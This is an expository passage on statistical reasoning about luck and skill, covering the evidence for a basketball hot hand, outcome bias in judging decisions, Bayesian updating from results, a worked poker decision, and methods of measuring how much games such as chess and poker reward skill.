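A high p-value from a short record is weak evidence against a hot hand. For one person with 100 results and streaks of three, the standard error is 20 points, so the corrected difference has to reach about 33 points to be significant at the 5% level. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points would require roughly 1,500 results from that person, and few people have a record that long under constant conditions.

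Pooling many players helps, but Ritzwoller and Romano argue that even the pooled experiments are too small. They suppose that half of all players always have a 50% chance of making a shot, while the rest rise to 53.8% after a streak of hits and fall to 46.2% after a streak of misses. That 3.8-point change is half the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of NBA shooting percentages in 2018–19. They think real players are unlikely to be streakier than this.

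The average difference in that world is 3.8 points. The standard error of the pooled average is about 1/√N for streaks of one and 2/√N for streaks of three, where N is the total number of shots. These formulas give the approximate chance that each of the four main experiments would detect the effect at the 5% level.

| Experiment | Players | Total shots | Chance of detection if one shot is enough to start a streak | Chance of detection if it takes three |
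|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell players, 1985 | 26 | 2,515 | 60% | 24% |
| Former college players, 1979 | 6 | 3,240 | 70% | 29% |
| NBA three-point contest | 34 | about 5,600 | 89% | 41% |
| Spanish semi-professionals | 10 | 8,400 | 97% | 54% |

To raise the chance of detection to 80% for streaks of three, an experiment would need about 17,000 shots.

The Cornell experiment gave a significant result after the correction, but a small experiment can mislead even when it passes the test. The standard error was 4.7 points, so an estimate had to be about 8 points or more to be significant. If the true average difference were 3.8 points, any significant estimate from this experiment would be at least twice that size.

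Ritzwoller and Romano also found that much of the Cornell evidence comes from one man, labelled Shooter 109 in the data. He missed his first nine shots, and soon afterwards made 16 of 17. He then missed 15 of 18 and made 16 in a row. If his shots are shuffled at random, only about one shuffle in 10,000 is as streaky by the simplest measure, which compares shots after one hit with shots after one miss. The 1985 article dismissed his result because one player in 26 should look significant by chance, but his p-value of 0.0001 is far below the threshold of about 0.002 that allows for testing 26 people. His record is good evidence that some players are streaky some of the time.

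Ritzwoller and Romano ran eight tests on the whole group, using two measures and streaks of one to four. Four were significant at the 5% level with Shooter 109 included, but only one was without him, the test of the difference after streaks of three that Miller and Sanjurjo had emphasised. However, removing him lowers the average corrected difference only from 13 points to about 11. The other players' results therefore still lean towards a hot hand, but the experiment is too small for us to conclude much about them.

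The true effect could also be larger than these estimates. Miller and Sanjurjo point out that three hits in a row are an unreliable sign that a player is hot, because cold players sometimes make three in a row too. Suppose a player is hot a fifth of the time, in long spells, and makes 70% of shots when hot and 45% otherwise. After three hits, the chance that the player is hot is only 48%, so the success rate is about 57%. After three misses, the success rate is about 46%. The measured difference is then 11 points, although the real difference between hot and cold is 25. If we compare shots after one hit with shots after one miss, the measured difference is only 4 points. Tests that look only at the previous shot can easily miss a hot hand this large.

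### Repeated sessions and real games

Testing the same person again is a better way to find out whether they are streaky. An early draft of *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2014) describes an experiment in which eight Spanish semi-professional players took 300 shots per session. The players shot from a fixed spot and did not bet on themselves, since moving around and betting might disturb their rhythm. The sessions took place in two phases six months apart, and RC, the hottest shooter from the first session, took part in extra sessions.

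RC was streaky in both phases and in nearly all of his six sessions. A player from the 1979 experiment was streaky in nearly all of nine sessions. RC's later sessions are a fair test of whether his streakiness was luck, because Miller and Sanjurjo had singled him out before those sessions took place. The group as a whole also had a hot hand in both phases, but players differed widely, and many shot worse after recent success.

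Miller and Sanjurjo (2024) published the finished study under the same title. They acknowledge that the earlier reversal of the 1985 result relied largely on a single statistic and on a data set too small for testing individuals, and they report strong evidence of a hot hand in four controlled data sets and within individuals over time. Ritzwoller and Romano, who had examined earlier versions of this work, noted one exceptionally streaky player in each of the Spanish and 1979 experiments, as at Cornell. The 1979 group as a whole showed no significant result for streaks of three (p = 0.34). Together, the experiments make it hard to argue that nobody has a hot hand, but how strong it is in an ordinary player remains very uncertain.

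Small experiments can yield more when evidence is combined across players. Koning (2023), in *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values*, divides a player's nonnegative streakiness score by its average over all shuffles of that player's record. This ratio, called an e-value, averages 1 if the order is random, and the ratios for independent players can be multiplied. Three players with a ratio of 3 each would give a product of 27, which chance alone would reach at most one time in 27, although none of the three records is convincing by itself. Koning applies the method to basketball data.

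Professional games supply far more shots than any experiment, but the conditions vary. The 1985 study found that players shot worse after several hits, but this effect disappears in later studies that control even partly for defensive pressure and shot position. Some more recent studies find that players' success rates vary even after controlling for shot difficulty. Miller and Sanjurjo argue in the 2014 draft that game data alone probably can't settle the question. If defenders crowd a hot player, the shots become harder and the hot hand may not show up in the data. A weak defence can also give its opponents clusters of hits when they are shooting no better than usual.

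Free throws avoid most of these problems because nobody guards the shooter and the distance is always the same. Simonsohn reviewed the later studies, which used much larger samples than the 1985 one, and estimated that players are 0 to 2 percentage points more likely to make a free throw after making the previous one. But one made free throw is weak evidence that a player is hot, so this small gain does not rule out a larger effect after longer streaks.

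### Whether people overrate it

Miller and Sanjurjo conclude that belief in the hot hand is not an illusion, though they accept that players and coaches may sometimes see a hot hand that isn't there or respond too strongly to a real one. Simonsohn accepts their correction but still thinks people overrate the effect. They disagree partly over what "overperceiving" the hot hand means. Simonsohn uses it to mean expecting a larger effect than there is, but Miller and Sanjurjo told him that for decades it had meant seeing an effect that did not exist.

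Simonsohn's simplest evidence comes from free throws. Fans in 1985 expected players to make the second throw 8 percentage points more often after a hit than after a miss, but the true gap is at most about 2 points. The bias from counting after streaks does not arise here, because each pair of throws has only one second throw. Miller and Sanjurjo object that fans do not usually think a player has a hot hand after making the first of two free throws. Simonsohn replies that this makes the test conservative, since people expected streakiness even where they had little reason to.

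Ritzwoller and Romano doubt that the survey answers mean much. They point out that questions about imaginary players can produce unreliable answers, and that asking about shots after a hit and after a miss may itself suggest a difference.

The other main evidence comes from bets in the Cornell experiment. Before each shot, the shooter and an observer each chose a high or a low bet. A high bet won 5 cents on a hit and lost 4 on a miss, and a low bet won 2 cents on a hit and lost 1 on a miss. The high bet was the better choice whenever the chance of a hit was above 50%.

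Shooters were much more likely to bet on a hit after making the previous shot. The correlation between making one shot and predicting a hit on the next was 0.40, but the correlation between making one shot and making the next was only 0.05. In the study of Olympian players, the figures were 0.45 and 0.06. To show how extreme these expectations are, Simonsohn simulated a player who makes 37.6% of shots after a miss, the worst rate in the NBA in 2019–20, and improves with each hit until reaching the league's best rate, 74.2%, after three in a row. Even this unrealistically streaky player's successive shots had a correlation of only 0.17.

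This evidence is limited because a bet does not reveal the probability a player has in mind. A player who thought the chance of a hit was 50.1% after a hit and 49.9% after a miss could sensibly base every bet on the previous shot, and would then appear to believe in a very large hot hand. Miller and Sanjurjo therefore think the bets show very little about how large an effect the players expected.

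Simonsohn gives three replies. First, people rarely predict uncertain events by a strict cut-off, and tend to predict an outcome about as often as they think it will happen. Second, if they did use a strict cut-off, many changes in belief, such as a rise from 35% to 45%, would not change their predictions, so the bets might understate their belief in the hot hand. Third, the correlation was strong for players at every level, including those who made far fewer than half their shots. Shooters therefore probably read too much into one shot, but these replies do not reliably show how much.

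However, when Miller and Sanjurjo pooled the bets instead of testing each person separately, they found that players' shooting percentage was about 7 points higher when the bettor had predicted a hit. In their own experiment, players ranked their teammates by how much they expected each to improve after three hits, without seeing the test. The correlation between these rankings and the real improvements was 0.60, so experienced players have some idea of who gets hot. But the players only ranked their teammates and didn't estimate the size of each improvement, so they could have had the order right while overestimating every teammate's improvement.

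An earlier blog post, *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), accepted the case for a real hot hand. It also accepted two findings from 1985, that fans greatly overestimate the effect and that people see a hot hand even in random sequences.

The evidence that people overrate the hot hand is strongest for single shots, especially free throws. For longer streaks, Ritzwoller and Romano found no study that measured beliefs and performance on the same scale. They propose an experiment in which an observer states the probability of a hit before each shot and is paid more for a high probability if the shot goes in and for a low one if it misses. Researchers could then directly compare the average change in the stated probabilities after a streak with the change in the shooter's success rate.

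## Judge the decision apart from its outcome

Poor decisions can lead to a run of good results that chance alone doesn't explain, and a good decision can turn out badly. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that a decision is a bet, so its quality depends on the stakes and the odds, not on the result. Even people who accept this tend to rate a decision higher when it turns out well, which is called outcome bias.

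### One decision with two endings

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments in which students judged decisions whose outcomes they already knew. In the first, 20 undergraduates were given 15 medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. In one version of the case the operation succeeded, and in another the man died.

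The students rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) through 0 (both choices equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to rate the thinking that went into the decision. On average they gave the physician 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the decision succeeded. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, lower in 9%, and the same in the rest. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the experiment probably understates the effect of outcomes on ratings.

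A second experiment, with 41 students and a scale from −30 to 30, found the same bias. In one case, a woman had a 5% chance of having a cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance was at least 20%. The available X-ray detected 80% of cancers and gave a false alarm for 20% of healthy people. A positive result would have raised the chance only to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.19), or 17%, so the physician had no reason to order it. When the physician skipped the test and the woman turned out to be healthy, students rated the decision −1.0. When she turned out to have cancer, they rated it −9.3.

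Students judging a medical case might suspect that the physician knew more than they were told, so the third experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. Forty students rated his choice to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated taking the $200 higher when the gamble would have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3).

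Perhaps the students took a "good decision" to mean one that ended well. In the fourth experiment, 29 students also predicted the physician's future competence from 0 to 100, for the benefit of prospective patients. The instructions said that someone else performed the operation and that the students knew everything the physician did. A good outcome still added about 3 points on each scale, even though the analysis excluded ratings from anyone who thought the outcome should count.

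The fifth experiment tested trust, using 111 students who each saw only one outcome. Each student imagined that another student was choosing card decks for both of them, and that both would win $20 if the card drawn was red and nothing if it was black. One deck was ordinary, and the other held an unknown mix of red and black cards. In one version, the other student drew first from the unknown mix and then switched to the ordinary deck.

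Switching was sensible after a black card and a mistake after a red one. If every mix was equally likely at the start, one red card raises the chance that the next is red from 1/2 to 2/3, and one black card lowers it to 1/3. So the student who lost had chosen better than the student who won. But after two wins, 13 of 29 subjects became more willing to let the other student choose for them again, and one became less willing. After two losses, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

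Baron and Hershey also asked the last eight people in their first experiment whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said they should not have, and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had not done so, yet all four had given higher average ratings to the cases that succeeded.

### The replication

The first experiment was small, and each student saw both endings. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, registered their analysis in advance and repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. Each person saw only one version and had to answer four questions about it correctly, including one about the death rate, before giving a rating.

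| Who decided to operate | Study | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Physician | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 |

In the replication, the gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. Both are large effects for a psychology experiment. The original gaps for this case were 0.53 and 0.21, but the two designs measure the effect differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. Nobody in either study rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from credit for success and how much from blame for failure.

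Unlike the 1988 students, the new participants generally thought they should take the outcome into account, giving an average answer of more than 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and they still rated the successful decision higher, 1.71 against 0.96, a gap of 0.64 standard deviations. With so few people, the size of the gap is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08), but the result agrees with what Baron and Hershey found. Everyone else used outcomes and thought it right to do so, which is a disagreement about standards as much as a mistake.

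Aiyer and colleagues also asked three questions that might help explain the effect. People who had read about a success thought outcomes mattered more, held the decider more responsible, and were more likely to think that most people would have made the same choice. In an analysis that was not part of the registered plan, only the last of these accounted for any of the bias, about 15%.

### Why the ending changes the verdict

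Baron and Hershey suggest that people learn that bad results tend to come from bad decisions, a rule that is usually sound, and apply it where it does not hold. Some subjects gave roughly this reason.

Another explanation is that people pay more attention to arguments that fit the outcome. When a patient dies, the 8% risk seems a stronger reason against operating than it did beforehand. In the second experiment, students rated the importance of each argument. When a physician had chosen surgery, they rated the arguments for it as more important if the outcome was good. This did not happen when the patient had chosen, or in the testing cases, so selective attention is at most part of the cause.

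Some people also treat luck as a personal quality. One subject wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Others may not have believed that the physician had only the information the experimenter described.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. It can lead to outcome bias, because the decision to operate looks reckless if the patient's death now seems foreseeable. Baron and Hershey accepted that this could happen in ordinary life, but they told their subjects the probabilities to rule it out. The bias they measured therefore probably does not depend on hindsight.

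In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) looked for both effects in judgements of a real decision. About two weeks after the 2012 Games, 123 people in Britain and 159 in Germany rated how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable this had been, and how good the 2005 decision to choose London had been. People who rated the Games higher also tended to rate the decision higher, with a correlation of 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany.

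If hindsight explained why the outcome affected people's ratings of the decision, those who thought the Games a success would have found success more foreseeable and rated the decision higher for that reason. This indirect effect was close to zero in both countries. With foreseeability held constant, each extra point for the Games on the four-point scale was associated with a rating of the decision 0.60 points higher in Britain and 0.57 in Germany. Each extra point for foreseeability was associated with a rating 0.15 points higher in Britain and 0.23 in Germany. So the two effects seem to be separate, and the effect of the outcome is larger.

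The evidence is weaker than an experiment would give because nobody could assign people at random to a good or a bad Olympics. Someone who had wanted London to win in 2005 might well have praised both the choice and the Games. Blank and colleagues do not think their result refutes the older view, and they expect the answer to vary from case to case.

They also note that "decision" can mean the whole event, including how it ended, or only the process of choosing. It is natural to say that having the fish was a good decision because the fish was delicious. In their own data, answers about whether the process was transparent, fair and responsible clustered together, but answers about whether it was "a good decision" did not cluster with them. This ambiguity may inflate the bias in studies that ask people to rate a decision. It does less to explain the card experiment, where subjects said whether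 they would trust the same person with their money again.

### Coaches and reporters

Professional coaches have more to lose than experimental subjects, and they judge their own decisions every week. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, a 2015 article by the economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price, examines how NBA coaches change their starting line-ups. Coaches should learn almost the same thing about their team from a one-point loss as from a one-point win. Price explains in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that, in data from over 20,000 games, teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one had nearly identical records in the five games before and the five games after. Yet coaches were 17% more likely to change the line-up after a close loss than after a close win.

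Coaches also responded slightly to the other team's free throws, which should not have affected their choice of starters. A team takes about 25 a game and makes 75% of them, so chance alone moves the percentage by about 9 points from night to night. The defending coach has almost no influence over that percentage, and it barely correlates with the margin that bookmakers predicted. Yet when opponents made 80% rather than 70%, coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change their starters for the next game.

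*Moral victories might spare you losing again*, a release from BYU, the economists' university, estimates that hasty line-up changes lead to about one extra loss per team per season. That figure depends on a model of what would have happened otherwise, so it is less certain than the change in line-ups itself.

Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) had already found the pattern in American football, in a working paper with the same title. They used 5,661 National Football League (NFL) games from 1985 to 2009 and measured strategy by the share of attacking plays on which a team tried to pass. Among games decided by six points or fewer, the winner was only 1.8 percentage points more likely than the loser to win its next game, which is within the range of chance. Yet a team that passed 10 percentage points more than average in such a game passed about 2.5 points more than average the following week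 if it had won, and about 1.5 points more if it had lost. Coaches also changed the attack when the defence had failed, and they reacted as strongly to losses the bookmakers had expected as to surprise losses.

Their model shows how a small bias can have this effect. Suppose the right game plan wins by 3 points on average and the wrong one loses by 3, while luck gives the margin a standard deviation of 13 points, about the real figure for NFL games. A coach is 60% sure of having the right plan. The coach should be 61% sure after a one-point win and 59% sure after a one-point loss, and so should keep the plan in either case.

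Suppose the coach also counts the win or loss as evidence, doubling the odds after a win and halving them after a loss, even though the margin already includes that information. A one-point win then raises the coach's confidence to 76%, while a one-point loss cuts it to 42% and leads the coach to change the plan. A coach who started 90% sure would keep the plan in both cases. The data also fit this. Teams that had won all their games in the first half of the season stuck with their strategy about equally after wins and losses, while teams that had lost them all stuck with it only after wins.

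In separate work, Lefgren and Platt found that football franchises fire coaches over results outside the coaches' control. A coach who expects this may change the line-up after a narrow loss to be seen doing something, in which case the outcome bias is partly the owner's. We can't tell from line-up data whether coaches make changes for this reason or because of their own outcome bias.

*Replication* (2023), in the *Journal of Economic Psychology*, reproduces the NBA result and reports the same pattern in the top women's professional league, college basketball and the NFL, although the pattern has weakened over time in some cases.

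Shots that hit the goalpost in football (soccer) come close to a natural experiment, because a few centimetres decide whether the ball bounces in or out. *Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) compares such shots taken from nearly the same place on the pitch. The researchers' article in The Conversation, *Skill vs luck*, reports that 2,387 shots went in and 10,679 bounced away, and that each scoring shot had a counterpart taken within 45 centimetres of it. The players who scored had played no better than those who did not, but journalists rated their matches much higher and coaches gave them more time on the pitch in the next match. UTS (2019) reports that the lucky goal helped most when it was critical to the result and when the player was not yet established.

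The result of a match can also affect the ratings of players who did nothing to decide it. In *Outcome Bias in Subjective Ratings of Performance*, Kausel, Rodríguez and Ventura (2019) studied reporters' ratings of 1,157 players in 43 matches that went to a penalty shoot-out. The result of a shoot-out seems to be unrelated to how well the teams played beforehand, but reporters gave higher ratings to players on the winning side, including those who took no penalties.

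People also judge their own decisions by the outcomes. In an experiment by Ratner and Herbst, described by Lefgren and colleagues, most students chose the investment with the clearly higher expected return. When they could choose again, 23% of those who had been unlucky switched to the worse investment, compared with 2% of those who had been lucky.

### When an outcome is evidence

Ignoring outcomes altogether is also a mistake, because they carry information. Suppose we are 70% sure that a player is good, and that good players win 60% of their games while ordinary players win 50%. The player wins one game. The chance of being good and winning was 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the chance of being ordinary and winning was 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Our belief that the player is good should therefore rise to 0.42/(0.42 + 0.15), or about 74%. After a loss it should fall to 0.28/(0.28 + 0.15), or about 65%.

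Each win multiplies the odds that the player is good by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each loss multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If you start out 70% confident that the player is good, four losses in a row bring your confidence to just under 50%. Somebody who decides after one loss that the player probably isn't good is giving that loss the weight of nearly four.

The multiplier is the chance of the outcome if the person is good, divided by its chance if the person is not, and it can be large. In 2016 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning the US presidential election, while others gave her as much as 99%, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Mad at Nate Silver About Election 2016?* Her loss had a chance of 28.6% on Silver's forecast and 1% on the most confident one, so it multiplied the odds in favour of Silver's forecast over the 99% one by nearly 29. Compared with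 a 50% forecast, it counted slightly against Silver's, by a factor of 1.75. Critics who treated all the forecasts as equally discredited ignored most of the information in the result.

Judging a single decision depends on who knew what. Baron and Hershey distinguish information that only the decider has, information that only the judge has (such as the outcome), and information they share. The outcome is relevant when the judge can use it to infer something about what the decider knew. Lefgren and colleagues give the example of a buyer who finds a massive mould problem soon after moving into a house and may reasonably suspect that the seller knew about it.

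Suppose a hospital believes that 90% of its surgeons choose patients carefully and that 5% of those surgeons' patients die, while the other 10% choose carelessly and 20% of their patients die. If the hospital knows nothing else about a surgeon, one death should lower its confidence that the surgeon is careful from 90% to 69%, while one survival should raise it only to 91%. Where failure is rare, a failure is much stronger evidence than a success, so it makes sense to investigate failures more often.

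A patient's death is a reason to review the surgeon's decision. Once the file shows what the surgeon knew about the patient's risk, the hospital should judge the decision on that information, because the death is no further evidence of whether it was sound. In Baron and Hershey's bypass case, the judge has all the information the physician had, including the 8% risk of death. That risk is the same whether the physician reasoned well or badly, so a death multiplies the odds that the decision was bad by exactly 1, leaving them unchanged.

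Outcomes should also count for more when the decider has reason to mislead the judge about what they knew. Under the economist Bengt Holmström's similar informativeness principle, rewards should depend on an imperfect sign of performance to the extent that the sign is likely to reflect performance. Paying a salesperson by results can be sensible when nobody can watch the sales calls. But when a shot goes in off the post in front of thousands of people and several cameras, judges learn almost nothing from the goal that they could not learn from the shot itself.

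An outcome can also correct the probabilities for next time, as the red card from the mystery deck did, but not when the odds are already known, as with an ordinary deck reshuffled after every draw. Baron and Hershey suspect that people give outcomes too much weight even when they are relevant.

### How to review one decision

A review should reconstruct the decision as it looked when the person made it. It helps to choose decisions for review by how much was at stake, not by how they turned out. Considering another option or finding out more could have improved almost any decision, but people tend to notice this only after a failure.

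1. **Information.** List what the person knew or could cheaply have found out at the time. Leave out everything that emerged later.
2. **Alternatives.** List the other choices that were open, including doing nothing.
3. **Probabilities.** Estimate how likely each result was under each choice, using only the first list.
4. **Stakes.** Put a value on each result for this person, and compare the choices.

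Suppose a poker player holds the ace of diamonds and the ace of clubs. Four of the five shared cards are on the table: the king and eight of spades, the five of diamonds and the two of clubs. The pot is $100, and the player bets their last $100. The opponent calls and turns over the queen and jack of spades, so they can win only if the last card is a spade. Of the 44 unseen cards, 9 are spades, which gives the player about an 80% chance of winning. The last card is a spade, and the player loses the hand and the $100.

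When the player bet, they knew their own cards, the four on the table, and how the opponent had been betting. They learned the 80% figure only when the opponent's cards were face up, so that number, like the outcome, doesn't justify the bet. It is still useful in a luck-adjusted score, which credits the player with 80% of such pots over a long record.

The main alternative was to check, which means betting nothing and waiting for the last card. For simplicity, assume nobody would have bet after that.

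To estimate the probabilities, the player has to guess which hands the opponent would call a $100 bet with. Say the opponent would have two spades half the time, a king and a queen 30% of the time, and three of a kind the other 20%. The aces win about 80% of the time against the spades, 89% against the king and queen, and 5% against three of a kind. Overall, the player should expect to win 67% of the time.

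A player who bets and wins ends up with $300, so with a 67% chance of winning, betting is worth about $202. Checking is worth the $100 the player kept plus 67% of the $100 pot, or about $167. Betting was better by about $35. If the opponent had folded, the player would have finished with $200, which is also more than checking is worth.

Betting is better than checking as long as the player wins more than half the time when called. With these numbers, that holds unless the opponent has three of a kind more than about 42% of the time. Critics of the bet should focus on how often the opponent has three of a kind, perhaps arguing that the opponent rarely calls large bets without a very strong hand. The calculation also assumes that the player can afford to lose $100, and a player who needed that money for rent was wrong to play at all.

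The opponent paid $100 for about a 20% chance at a $300 pot, a chance worth about $61. Unless they had good reason to think the player was bluffing, the call was a mistake, even though their record will show a $200 win. The player can learn something from the opponent's cards, but not from the last spade, because an opponent who calls large bets with hands like that is worth betting against more often.

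## Find out how much the game rewards skill

How much weight a record deserves depends partly on the activity. Ten straight wins are strong evidence of ability at chess but only of luck at roulette. Most activities lie somewhere in between, and courts often have to decide where. US federal law targets online betting on games that depend predominantly on chance, and Dutch and German law draw similar lines, so most of the research concerns gambling, especially poker. *Measuring skill and chance in games* (Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, 2020) points out that reading "predominantly" as more than 50% leaves open what the 50% is a share of.

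Researchers have tried to find out how much a game rewards skill by comparing types of player, measuring how widely players' ratings spread, and checking whether the same people keep winning.

### Compare a beginner, an expert and a player who knows the cards

Peter Borm and Ben van der Genugten of Tilburg University designed a measure of how much a game rewards skill to fit the Dutch gambling law, and Dreef (2005) extended it in *Skill and Strategy in Games*. The measure uses the average results of three types of player. A beginner has just learned the rules and plays a simple strategy. An expert plays the best possible strategy. An imaginary third player plays as well as the expert but also knows how the cards will fall and what opponents will do when they act at random.

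The gap between the beginner and the expert is what a player can gain by learning. The gap between the expert and the imaginary player is what chance costs even the best player. The share of skill is the first gap divided by the sum of the two:

skill = (expert − beginner) / (imaginary player − beginner)

Roulette scores 0, because an expert does no better than a beginner, and chess scores 1.

Dreef works through a very small version of poker. Three players each put 2 units into the pot and receive one card, which is high or low with equal chance. They take turns choosing to pass or bet 8. Once someone has bet, the others must match the bet or fold. The highest card wins, and players with equal cards split the pot. If everyone passes, they take their money back.

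The beginner bets or calls with a high card, and passes or folds with a low one. The expert in the first seat sometimes passes with a high card, as a trap. To make the test as hard as possible, the other two players always work together against the one being measured. The average results per game are:

| Player | First seat | Second seat | Third seat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.167 |
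| Expert | −0.083 | −0.083 | 0.10 | −0.022 |
| Knows the cards | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Learning adds 0.144 units per game and knowing the cards adds another 0.522, so skill's share of the total is 0.144/0.667, or about 22%.

This figure depends heavily on what we assume about the beginner. If the casino's leaflet explained bluffing, a beginner might lose only half as much, 0.083 per game, and the share of skill would then fall to about 10% under the same rules. Dreef also leaves judges to decide how high the share must be for a game to count as one of skill. *Measuring Skill in More-Person Games with Applications to Poker*, which modifies the measure again, classes another simplified form of poker as a game of skill.

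The imaginary player needs to know the opponents' random choices because some games are gambling even without cards or dice. Suppose two people each secretly lay down a coin, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. The best strategy is to choose at random, which a beginner will probably do anyway. An earlier version of the measure counted only outside sources of chance, so it would have rated this a game of pure skill. With Dreef's change, the game scores 0.

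Real poker is much harder to analyse. Potter van Loon and colleagues judged in 2015 that nobody could apply the method accurately to no-limit Texas hold'em because the game has too many possible situations. Computers have since made a near-perfect expert easier to find. *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker* (Lambrecht, 2020) cites a 2017 result in which a program outperformed human players. Anyone using the method would still have to decide how a beginner plays.

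### Measure how far apart the ratings spread

Another approach uses only the results of real players. If a game rewards skill, some players will win much more often than others, and a good rating system will give them very different ratings.

The usual system is the one that Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference d between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, which is the chance of winning if the game has no draws:

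expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A 100-point lead raises the higher-rated player's expected score to 64%, and a 200-point lead raises it to 76%. After each match, both ratings change by k × (actual result − expected score), where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If k is 20, a win for a player with a 100-point lead adds 20 × (1 − 0.64), or about 7 points, and a loss subtracts about 13.

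A large k lets ratings adjust quickly, but it also makes them jump around after lucky results. Duersch and colleagues start every player at zero and, for each game, choose the k that minimises the squared difference between expected and actual scores. The best k was 57 for chess and about 5 for two-player poker. In a game of pure chance it is close to zero, because past results don't help predict future ones, so all the ratings stay close to zero.

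They then measured the standard deviation of the ratings among people who had played at least 25 matches. Each poker match was an online tournament with a $3.50 entry fee, in which two people played until one had all the chips.

| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Expected score of a player one standard deviation better | Matches before that player has a 75% chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
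| Go | 279 | 83% | 1 |
| Tennis | 219 | 78% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 73% | 3 |
| Chess with half the results random | 45 | 56% | 27 |
| Skat (a German card game) | 29 | 54% | 65 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 54% | 89 |
| Poker, two players | 23 | 53% | 105 |
| Crazy Eights, two players | 15 | 52% | 239 |

The fourth row is the benchmark that Duersch and colleagues call "50%-chess". They took 4.25 million real chess games, replaced the results of a randomly chosen half with coin flips, keeping draws as common as in real chess, and then rated all the players again. They count a game as predominantly skill if its players' ratings are more widely spread than the ratings in this mixture.

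Poker rewards skill much less than chess does. Researchers had to replace about three quarters of chess results with coin flips to get a spread among players as narrow as poker's, and about 85% when they started from an invented game that the better player always wins. Still, skill had a statistically significant effect in every two-player game they tested, since players who had done well in the past tended to do better in their next match.

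However, the spread of ratings probably understates skill in games with a lot of luck. A chess player who is one standard deviation better than an opponent scores 73% in real chess, and so should score about 61% when half the results are random. That corresponds to a lead of roughly 80 rating points, but the measured spread was only 45. This is probably partly because k is much smaller in the mixture (12 instead of 57), so players who start at zero take far longer to reach a rating that matches their skill. Among people with at least 100 matches, the spread rises from 45 to 57 for the mixture and from 23 to 31 for two-player poker, which remains well below the benchmark.

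Edelkamp (2021) points out in *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* that these ratings also ignore the cards, so a skat player gains as much for winning with a superb hand as with a poor one. His system adjusts for each player's estimated chance of winning with the cards they were dealt, which should remove some of the luck from the ratings.

Duersch and colleagues give two reasons why some people can make a living from poker even if it is mostly chance. Online professionals play a great many matches, so a small advantage adds up. They also look for weak opponents. The average difference in strength between two opponents was 1.32 standard deviations in two-player poker but only 0.66 in chess, where players are usually closely matched.

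### Check whether the same people keep winning

In a game of pure chance, past results do not help predict future ones. If players who do well in one period tend to do well in the next, a pattern called persistence, the game involves some skill. Potter van Loon and colleagues followed online players over two half-years and found persistence, but how much depended on how the results were averaged.

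The former top tenth did better than the former bottom tenth in every case. Counting every player equally gives a lot of influence to players with few hands, while counting every hand equally lets the busiest players dominate. Weighting each player by the square root of their number of hands is a compromise.

The ranking method also matters. A player who won 500 big blinds over 1,000 hands has a higher win rate than one who won 40,000 over 100,000, but the second record is much stronger evidence of skill. Potter van Loon and colleagues therefore also ranked players by their win rate divided by its standard error. The table shows big blinds won per 100 hands in the second half-year, before the site's commission.

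| How players count | Top tenth by win rate | Bottom tenth by win rate | Top tenth by win rate ÷ standard error | Bottom tenth by win rate ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every player equally | −23.0 | −42.5 | −7.0 | −31.8 |
| By square root of hands | −0.2 | −16.5 | 5.2 | −12.2 |
| Every hand equally | 5.1 | −5.9 | 6.2 | −3.9 |

Ranking by win rate alone also mixes good players with lucky ones who played few hands or took large risks. Of the top tenth by win rate who kept playing, 13.6% were in the top tenth again, but 12.3% fell to the bottom tenth. Chance alone would put 10% in each. With the other ranking, 20.7% stayed in the top tenth and 5.4% fell to the bottom tenth.

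The gap between the groups shrank because of regression to the mean, not because the players' skill changed. Potter van Loon and colleagues also compared each player's first 10,000 hands with the next 10,000. A player who did 10 big blinds per 100 hands better than another in the first set did only about 1.5 better, on average, in the second. After allowing for luck in both sets, they found that differences in skill stayed nearly constant.

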